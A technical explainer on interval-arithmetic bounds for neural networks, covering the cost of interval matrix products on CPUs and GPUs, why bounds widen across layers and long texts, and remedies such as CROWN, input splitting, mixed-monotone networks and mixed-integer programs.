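The best-known timings come from Rump's 2012 paper. They are now mainly of historical interest, since the tests ran on an Intel Core 2 Duo, but they show how much the choice of method matters. The programs were written in C, and each time is a multiple of the time for one ordinary matrix product of the same size.

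| Dimension | Exact method | Profil library | Midpoint-radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 823 | 148 | 5.6 |
| 500 | 1,191 | 203 | 5.1 |
| 2,000 | 1,322 | 218 | 4.4 |

At dimension 2,000, the four-product version of Rump's method took 4.4 times as long as an ordinary matrix product, close to the factor of four expected from its four products. When one matrix was known exactly, the midpoint-radius method took 3.3 times as long as an ordinary product, Profil took 36 times as long, and the exact method took 774 times as long.

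For n × n matrices, the exact method changes the rounding mode about 2n³ times, or 16 billion times when n is 2,000. Profil reduces this to 2n², or 8 million, when multiplying a known matrix by an interval matrix. The midpoint-radius method changes the rounding mode twice, regardless of matrix size.

In Matlab, where each command has a fixed overhead, small matrices were relatively slower.

| Dimension | Rump (3 products) | Rump (4) | Nguyen–Revol (5) | Nguyen–Revol (7) |
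|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| 2,000 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

By dimension 5,000, each method takes almost exactly as long as expected from its number of products. At dimension 100, that number is a poor guide to the time, since the five-product method was no faster than the seven-product one, though Rump warns that times for the smallest matrices are hard to measure reliably.

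### What "less than 2" means on many cores

Revol and Théveny compared two interval programs on matrices up to 3,500 × 3,500. Both compute the five-product version of the Nguyen–Revol method. One calls Intel's optimized library, MKL, and its bounds are not guaranteed, because MKL may add numbers in a different order from one call to the next. The other, which Revol and Théveny wrote by hand, fixes the order. On a single core, the handwritten program took less than twice as long as the MKL one. The overhead of "less than 2" that they report is therefore relative to another interval program, not to an ordinary matrix product.

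The MKL program took about five times as long as an ordinary matrix product, so the hand-written program took up to about ten times as long as the ordinary product.

Even this speed took a lot of work to reach. A plain version with three nested loops took about 35 times as long as an ordinary matrix product. Splitting the matrices into blocks that fit in fast memory helped slightly, and rewriting the inner loop with instructions that process several numbers at once made it about four times faster. The compiler could not do this by itself.

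For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the hand-written program was 1.4 times slower than the MKL version on one core, about equally fast on eight, and 1.5 times faster on 32. At 32 cores, the MKL version used only about 30% of the machine's potential, because the cores of each processor share one connection to memory. The hand-written program used about 70%. Its loop computes four of the five products together, so it reads the data fewer times and its threads wait for each other less often.

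These tests make the guaranteed program look somewhat better than it is. To compare the programs on the first four products, Revol and Théveny let all of them use MKL for the fifth, which must be rounded up. A fully guaranteed program would need a library that computes in the rounding mode the program sets, or another hand-written loop.

### Graphics processors

Ozaki and colleagues timed interval products in 2021 on an NVIDIA Quadro RTX 5000, a GPU that is much slower in 64-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic. An ordinary product of 10,000 × 10,000 matrices took 6.4 seconds in 64-bit arithmetic, 0.39 seconds in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.16 seconds on tensor cores with 16-bit inputs.

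Because of this difference, computing the radii adds little time when the midpoints need 64 bits. For matrices of dimension 9,000, an interval product with one 64-bit midpoint product and two 32-bit radius products took 6.1 seconds. An ordinary 64-bit product would take an estimated 4.7 seconds, based on scaling the times for neighbouring sizes, so the interval product took about 1.3 times as long.

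The comparison looks worse for a network that already runs in 32 bits. The fastest method that splits the midpoints into 32-bit pieces, with k = 2 pieces, took 2.5 seconds. That is about nine times as long as an ordinary 32-bit product of that size, which would take about 0.28 seconds, although the published count for the method is three products.

Part of the discrepancy arises because the paper's formula for the number of products, k(k − 1)/2 + 2, leaves out k products that appear in the paper's own equation for the midpoint. The correct total is k(k + 1)/2 + 2, or five products for k = 2 and 17 for k = 5. The times confirm this, since going from k − 1 to k pieces added almost exactly k times 0.28 seconds for every k from 3 to 7. At that rate, five products account for about 1.4 of the 2.5 seconds. The rest presumably went into splitting, rounding and adding matrices.

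Tensor cores helped only with large matrices. With k = 7, they cut the time by 35% at dimension 9,000 but increased it by 65% at dimension 1,000, from 0.039 to 0.065 seconds. The program has to rescale the matrices to fit the narrow range of 16-bit numbers, and for small matrices the rescaling takes more time than the faster multiplication saves.

### Timings from certified training

Abstract Gradient Training takes about four times as many operations as ordinary training, but Sosnin and colleagues report that it typically adds less than a twofold overhead. In the 2024 paper, the total running time is also less than twice that of standard training. The 2025 experiments, and possibly the 2024 ones, ran on a server with two NVIDIA L40 GPUs.

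In tests on private predictions, a single training run with bounds took two to four times as long as ordinary training. Training the film-review classifier took about 55 seconds with bounds and 25 seconds without them, a factor of 2.2.

The slowdown factors are probably small because the networks are small. The electricity model had 50 hidden units, and the convolutional networks needed gradient bounds only for their dense layers. In such small models, loading data and starting calculations take much of the time, with or without bounds. A network made of layers like the 1,024-unit example should have a slowdown closer to the one implied by the operation count.

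Even a factor of four is small compared with the overhead of other certification methods. On the MNIST digits, Sosnin and colleagues computed their bounds in a few seconds. Deep partition aggregation took about 20 hours, or 0.4 minutes for each of its 3,000 models, though its models were larger.

In a test with 128 data points and a model with ten parameters, interval bounds took 2.2 seconds. Linear programming took between 60 and 157 seconds, depending on how many training steps it analysed together. An exact formulation of the whole training run took 3,240 seconds and gave bounds 22 times narrower. Solving the exact problem one training step at a time took 290 seconds, but the bounds were 13 times as wide as those for the whole run. Solving it in stretches of three to seven steps took 15 to 19 hours.

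### Why the clock disagrees with the count

An operation count leaves out the time a processor spends fetching data. For the example layer, one matrix product moves about 6 MiB and performs 85 operations per byte, so arithmetic usually takes most of the time. Element-wise multiplication moves 12 bytes per operation, so moving data takes most of its time.

The running time of interval element-wise multiplication depends heavily on how the program is written. For each entry, the interval version reads four numbers and writes two, while the ordinary version reads two and writes one. A program that does everything in one pass therefore moves twice as much data and takes about twice as long, even though it performs ten times as many operations. If the program instead calls a separate routine for each of the four multiplications and six comparisons, and each routine reads two numbers and writes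 one, it moves 30 numbers per entry instead of three and takes about ten times as long.

When the batch contains only one input, reading the weights takes most of a layer's time, because each weight is used in just one multiplication and one addition. Computing Wm and |W|r with two library calls means reading two matrices, which takes twice as long as the ordinary layer. A custom routine could read W once, compute both results, and take hardly longer than the ordinary layer.

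Each kernel, a separate routine that the main program starts on the GPU, adds a fixed delay, typically several microseconds. At 50 trillion operations per second, the matrix product in the example takes only about 11 microseconds, so a dozen small kernels for absolute values, conversions and minimums can take longer than the products. Larger batches and kernels that combine several steps reduce this overhead.

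The comparison also changes if only the ordinary network runs on tensor cores. On the GPU that Ozaki and colleagues tested, tensor cores multiplied 8,000 × 8,000 matrices 2.9 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Three 32-bit products for Rump's method would therefore take 8.6 times as long as one tensor-core product. An interval program can use tensor cores too, but it must then widen the radii to cover the rounding of the inputs to 16 bits and the tensor cores' own errors.

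## Why bounds loosen over many operations, and how to tighten them

Interval bounds tend to widen as they pass through a network, even when every operation is exact. Each layer returns a box, which can't represent relations between its entries, so the next layer has to allow for combinations that never occur. Over many layers, this can widen the bounds by far more than the factor of 1.5 that a single Rump product can. Several methods reduce the widening, but they all either require more computation or limit what the network can learn.

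### Growth from layer to layer

Take a network with known weights W_1, …, W_L and no activation functions, and let r be the radius of its input. The first layer's output has radius |W_1|·r, the second layer's has radius |W_2|·|W_1|·r, and the last layer's has radius

|W_L| ··· |W_1|·r.

The whole network multiplies its input by the single matrix W_L ··· W_1, so the hull has radius

|W_L ··· W_1|·r.

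In the hull, positive and negative contributions cancel before we take absolute values, which can't happen in the layer-by-layer calculation. Xie and Alanwar derive the same two expressions for a system that updates its state step by step. The two expressions are equal if all the matrices are diagonal or have no negative entries.

Interval bounds loosen when layers repeatedly apply the matrix H with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. H·H is the identity, so two such layers return the input unchanged. If both inputs have radius 1, the first layer gives radius √2, which is exact. The second layer gives (√2 + √2)/√2 = 2, although the true radius is 1 again. The box doubles in width every two layers, so after 20 layers it is 1,024 times too wide. This happens because H tilts a square by 45 degrees, and the upright box around the tilted square is √2 times as wide as the original. The next layer then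 tilts this larger box. Mathematicians call this the wrapping effect.

Interval bounds loosen even faster when the weights are random. Suppose the entries of an n × n weight matrix are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n, which keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer. The absolute values in each row add up to about √(2n/π), so with n = 1,024 each linear layer multiplies the radius by about 25. The product of several such matrices has entries of about the same size as those of a single matrix, so the hull stays about 25 times as wide as the input at any depth. After three layers, the computed radius is about 16,600 times that of the input, which overestimates the hull's radius by a factor of about 650. A ReLU halves the width of an interval centred on zero, which would reduce the growth to about 13-fold per layer.

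### When the same matrix appears more than once

Uncertain weights add a second loss if a matrix occurs repeatedly, as in a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every time step. The square A² of an uncertain matrix is still manageable. For i ≠ j, entry (i, j) contains the terms A_ii·A_ij + A_ij·A_jj, which use A_ij twice. Rewriting them as

A_ij·(A_ii + A_jj)

removes the repetition. With A_ij in [1, 3], A_ii in [1, 2] and A_jj in [−2, −1], the first form gives [−5, 5] and the second gives [−3, 3]. On the diagonal, the only repetition is A_ii², and the rule for squares covers it. Each entry of A² then uses every uncertain number once, so interval arithmetic returns the hull in polynomial time. Horáček and colleagues write that evaluating A² by interval arithmetic is enough, but this holds only for the rewritten formula.

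No such rewriting works for A³ in general, because even computing an enclosure of fixed accuracy is NP-hard, as Goldsztejn notes. The problem gets harder as the matrix grows, so small cases can still be easy.

Bounds can become extremely loose in long formulas with many powers. Goldsztejn encloses the exponential of a 2 × 2 matrix with one uncertain entry t in [−3, −2]. One entry of the result is e^t, whose true range is about [0.050, 0.135]. The usual power series, 1 + t + t²/2 + …, gives [−6.26, 6.44], which is 148 times as wide as the true range, because interval arithmetic treats each power of t as a separate unknown. The bounds are tighter if we compute the exponential of a fraction of the matrix and then square the result repeatedly. Dividing the matrix by 8 and squaring three times shrinks the interval for this entry to about [0.031, 0.20], twice as wide as the true range.

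### What a ReLU network can and cannot achieve

How much the bounds loosen depends on the weights, so a better choice of network might avoid the problem. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that, for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region and every tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true range on every box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to a broad class of other activation functions.

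Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved an apparently opposite result. Suppose a network classifies points by the sign of its output, and the correct classes for −2, 0 and 2 are −, + and −. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a network could correctly classify everything closer than 1 to each point. But for every ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, there is some radius below 1 at which interval arithmetic cannot prove that the classification is correct around all three points.

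The proof starts from continuity, which forces a network that is correct at all these distances to output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where the classes meet. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, the interval bounds on some box strictly between them contain that value. Here, the bounds on some box inside (−1, 1) contain 0, so they don't prove that the output is positive there.

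Two small networks make it clear why the theorems are compatible. The first computes

f(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

which equals 1 − |x| and is correct at every radius below 1. On [−a, a] its true minimum is 1 − a, but interval arithmetic returns 1 − 2a, so the proof works only for a < 0.5.

The second network uses two steep ramps, centred on −1 and 1, that each rise from 0 to 1 over a distance η. Its output is twice the first ramp minus twice the second, minus 1. If each ramp is computed as 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, t)), where t is a linear function of x, interval arithmetic bounds each ramp exactly. The lower bound on the output over [−a, a] is then positive for every a below 1 − η/4. With η = 0.04, the proof works for every radius below 0.99.

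For any radius fixed in advance, there is therefore a network that works, though it needs steeper slopes. No single network works for all radii up to 1, because the true minimum falls below any fixed δ as the radius approaches 1, and the existence theorems no longer help.

Networks with one hidden layer have a stricter limit, because they can't nest one ReLU inside another. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating classes and a radius α of at most 1. For ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points or more, no one-hidden-layer network can be proved correct with intervals, although it can still be correct at all these distances. This threshold is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

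Mirman and colleagues suggest that their results explain a gap on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy had reached about 60% and ordinary accuracy more than 95%. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for this, because a benchmark fixes one radius, and the existence theorems show that a suitable network exists for any fixed radius below half the distance between the classes. Finding such a network is a likelier obstacle. The existence theorems don't provide a training method, and Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into one with tight interval bounds is NP-hard.

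### Long texts

A recurrent network reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, updating a state at each one, so a text of 1,000 tokens resembles a network with 1,000 layers. Xie and Alanwar tested over how many tokens interval bounds remain useful in small two-layer models that classify film reviews. They put up to 4,096 tokens of neutral licence text before each review and recorded their predictions before the main runs. In one test they perturbed every token slightly. In another they perturbed a single token at increasing distances from the end and measured the certified radius, which is the largest perturbation for which the bounds still proved the classification.

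The outcome depended on how the model updates its state:

- Mamba and two related designs multiply each entry of the state by its own factor between 0 and 1, so nothing wraps. The looseness of the bounds hardly changed between 256 and 4,096 tokens of added text. In Mamba, the certified radius was 10 to 18 times as large for a token 1,024 places from the end as for the last one, because distant tokens matter less.
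- Another design rotates pairs of entries. Its bounds were useless even without added text, and from 1,024 added tokens they exceeded the range of 64-bit numbers on almost every review.
- The older LSTM and GRU designs mix the entries of the state through gates. Within 16 tokens the certified radius fell to about 1/8,000 of its value for the last token or less, and from 128 tokens on the bounds proved nothing.

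A small example shows why interval bounds fail with rotations. The matrix with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6) rotates a vector by 45 degrees and shortens it by 15%. The absolute values in each row add up to 1.2, so the interval box grows by 20% per step. If an input of size up to ε enters both state entries with weight ½ at each step, the state's length never exceeds 4.7ε, but the box has a radius of about 200 million ε after 100 steps.

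Disks don't change shape when they rotate, so using one disk for each pair of entries let Xie and Alanwar certify 89% and 93.5% of the reviews for their two rotating models, even when the added text grows without limit. The gated models have no equally simple remedy. The true effect of a small disturbance fades along the text, but the computed intervals widen by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per token.

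Stable bounds can still be loose. In the Mamba-type models, after ordinary training, the bounds lost 500 to 180,000 times as much of the classification margin as the true gradient implied, and this loss arose within the individual steps. The models were also tiny, with 64 units per layer, and covered only one main task.

### Merging layers and splitting the input

The remedy that takes the least computation is to merge consecutive known linear maps before bounding them. Two layers with matrix H merge into the identity, which removes the overestimation. Merging takes one extra matrix product, and the program can reuse the result for every input. An activation function between layers normally prevents merging, but a ReLU whose input is certainly positive changes nothing, so the layers on either side of it can still merge. If the ReLU's input is certainly negative, its output is zero.

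The other simple remedy is to split the input box into pieces, bound the output on each piece, and take the smallest interval that contains all the results. In the running example with exact weights, the output is max(0, z1) − max(0, z2), with z1 in [−2, 3] and z2 in [−1, 4]. IBP gives [−4, 3], while the true range is [−4, 2.33]. Splitting the range of x1 in half gives [−2.5, 2.5] for the lower half and [−4, 2.5] for the upper half, so the combined upper bound falls to 2.5. Splitting x2 in half instead leaves the bounds at [−4, 3].

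The choice of which input to split therefore matters, as does the number of inputs. Halving the interval of every input in a network with d inputs creates 2^d boxes, which is manageable for a controller with four inputs but impossible for an image with 784 pixels.

### Linear bounds

CROWN combines the layers even when activation functions separate them. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line above it and another below it. For an input z in [l, u], the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line is λz for some λ between 0 and 1. CROWN then substitutes these lines backwards through the network until only the original inputs remain, so that contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

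In the running example, the upper line for the first ReLU is 0.6·z1 + 1.2, and the lower line for the second is λ·z2. The output is therefore at most

0.6·(x1 − 2·x2) + 1.2 − λ·(3·x1 + x2).

A common rule sets λ = 1 when u is larger than |l|, as it is here. The largest value over the input box is then 3.4, which is worse than IBP's bound of 3. With λ = 0.2, it is 2.6. The variant α-CROWN searches for the best slopes, which takes much longer.

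| Method | Bounds on the output | Overestimation factor |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [−4, 2.33] | 1 |
| IBP | [−4, 3] | 1.11 |
| IBP with x1 cut in half | [−4, 2.5] | 1.03 |
| CROWN, usual slopes | [−5, 3.4] | 1.33 |
| CROWN, best slopes | [−4, 2.6] | 1.04 |

In Xie and Alanwar's tests, IBP did better in some cases and CROWN-based bounds did better in others. In the gated models, IBP proved nothing about a token 64 places from the end, while CROWN kept at least a tenth of the last token's certified radius on every review they tried. Each CROWN bound took almost three minutes. When the perturbation replaced words with near-synonyms, IBP certified between 38.5% and 59% of the reviews in models trained with IBP. CROWN-IBP, a faster mixture of the two methods, certified between 9% and 48%, and fewer than IBP for every model. One reason is that it used a single linear relaxation for each function,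 which was not always the best one. A program can also compute both sets of bounds and keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound, because the intersection of two enclosures is an enclosure.

Uncertain weights complicate the backward substitution. The sign of a weight determines whether CROWN uses the upper or the lower line, and a weight interval that contains zero has no definite sign. Sosnin and colleagues solve this by making the coefficients of the combined linear bounds intervals too. The final step multiplies these intervals by the input box and takes the extreme values. They keep plain intervals for the backward pass because linear bounds on softmax can be orders of magnitude looser than the interval [0, 1] that contains any probability.

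### Training networks whose bounds stay tight

Training can also produce a network whose bounds are tighter. After certified training, the looseness that Xie and Alanwar measured fell from 500–180,000 to about 2 or less. But in their first training study, accuracy on unperturbed reviews was 62–68% after standard IBP training, compared with 86–91% after ordinary training.

Tight bounds on short texts don't guarantee tight bounds on longer ones. In Mamba, a state entry that changes very slowly accumulates little uncertainty during a training text, but can reach its full range over a longer one. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by slowing these entries down. To counter this, Xie and Alanwar computed the penalty from bounds that hold for any number of repetitions of an added passage. With this penalty and a limit on how slowly entries could change, one of the Mamba-like designs reached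 83.7% accuracy and kept certificates for 72.2% of the reviews. Two of three Mamba models stayed below 78% accuracy. The Mamba-like design retained no detectable trace of a review after 4,096 further tokens, so it is a poor choice for tasks that need a long memory.

A more radical approach removes the wrapping by design. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference of two subnetworks, P − Q, whose weights are all non-negative. With increasing activation functions, P and Q can only rise when an input rises. For inputs between x^L and x^U, the output therefore lies in

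[P(x^L) − Q(x^U), P(x^U) − Q(x^L)].

This takes two ordinary forward passes. IBP gives the same bounds in exact arithmetic, and the only loss comes from the final subtraction.

That loss can still be large. The function 1 − |x − 1| has the range [0, 1] on [0, 2]. Writing it as x − 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives [−2, 2], while min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1]. No choice of P and Q gives a narrower interval, because the width is at least the function's total rise and fall, which here is 1 + 1 = 2. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore add the width to the training objective, which favours functions with less movement as well as better choices of P and Q.

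The next table gives their results for eight-layer networks trained on a function of one variable. All four methods bounded the same sign-constrained networks.

| Method | Width relative to sampled range | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Two forward passes | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| IBP | 1.05 | 2.35 |
| CROWN | 1.26 | 53.8 |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 4,330 |

The constraint reduced accuracy only slightly, lowering R² (the share of variance that the model explains) by at most 0.011. But shallow networks had loose bounds, and with two layers the enclosure was 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range. A strong penalty on width also lowered R² from almost 1 to 0.86 in a model of connected water tanks. All the tests were small regression problems, so it is unclear whether the design would work for image or language models.

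### Exact bounds from mixed-integer programs

An optimization solver can account for dependency that intervals ignore. The program treats every quantity in the network as a variable and asks for the smallest and largest possible output. To encode a ReLU with input z and output a, it adds a variable s, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and requires

a ≥ z, a ≤ z + M·(1 − s) and 0 ≤ a ≤ M·s,

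where M is a sufficiently large constant. (The formula in the paper by Sosnin and colleagues has −M·s in the second condition, which would rule out valid cases.) Interval arithmetic is still useful here, because it supplies a safe value for M.

If the weights are uncertain, the program also contains products of two variables, which makes it a mixed-integer quadratic program. Solvers take a long time to solve these, so Sosnin and colleagues tried two simplifications. One replaces each product with linear bounds. The other lets s take any value between 0 and 1.

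They compared the methods on the ten-parameter classifier from the previous section, in which one of the 128 training labels could be wrong. The table gives the combined width of the ten parameter intervals after 14 training steps. The times are for analysing the whole run at once, except for interval arithmetic, which always works step by step.

| Method | Width, one step at a time | Width, whole run | Time |
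|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | not applicable | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear program | 311.3 | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Quadratic program | 296.4 | 201.9 | 9.2 hours |
| Mixed-integer linear program | 207.5 | 16.6 | 2.5 hours |
| Mixed-integer quadratic program | 198.5 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Almost all the improvement came from combining on-off variables with an analysis of the whole run. Some of these variables record which label is wrong, so the same label has to be wrong at every step. If they can take fractional values, many labels can be slightly wrong at once. Replacing the products with linear bounds widened the result much less, from 15.3 to 16.6.

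Exact programs are practical only for very small models. They also can't represent cross-entropy loss exactly, so Sosnin and colleagues used a simpler loss function.

### Comparing the bounds with sampled extremes

One can check how loose a bound is by running the ordinary network on many permitted inputs and weights and recording the lowest and highest results. Because the sampled range lies inside the hull, which lies inside the enclosure, dividing the enclosure's radius by the sampled radius gives an upper limit on the overestimation factor. The bounds are tight if this ratio is 1.05, but a ratio of 50 may only mean that the samples missed the extremes.

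Random samples rarely come close to the extremes of the true range when there are many inputs. For the sum of 1,024 inputs, each in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives the exact range, ±1,024, but the largest of 10,000 random sums is typically only about 70. Comparing the two would make the interval look 14 times too wide. To find the maximum, it is better to follow the gradient, moving each input to its upper limit if its derivative is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. This takes one step for a linear function. For a network, the search should be repeated from several starting points, as in a simulated attack.

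When only a few changes are possible, one can try them all. Sosnin and colleagues retrained their small classifier with each label flipped in turn and found that the retrained models reached every bound from the exact program. The certificates based on these bounds still missed some stable predictions, because a box allows all ten parameters to take their extreme values at once.

Comparing the two ranges after every layer shows where the loss begins. Sampling is unnecessary for very small boxes. Xie and Alanwar show that the looseness then approaches the sum of the absolute contributions of every path through the network, divided by the sum of the absolute values of the true derivatives. In the running example, both units are on at the input (0.5, −0.5). The paths contribute 1 + 3 for x1 and 2 + 1 for x2, for a total of 7. The true derivatives are −2 and −3, and their absolute values add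 up to 5. Interval bounds on a tiny box around this input are therefore 1.4 times as wide as the true range, and making the box smaller does not improve the ratio.
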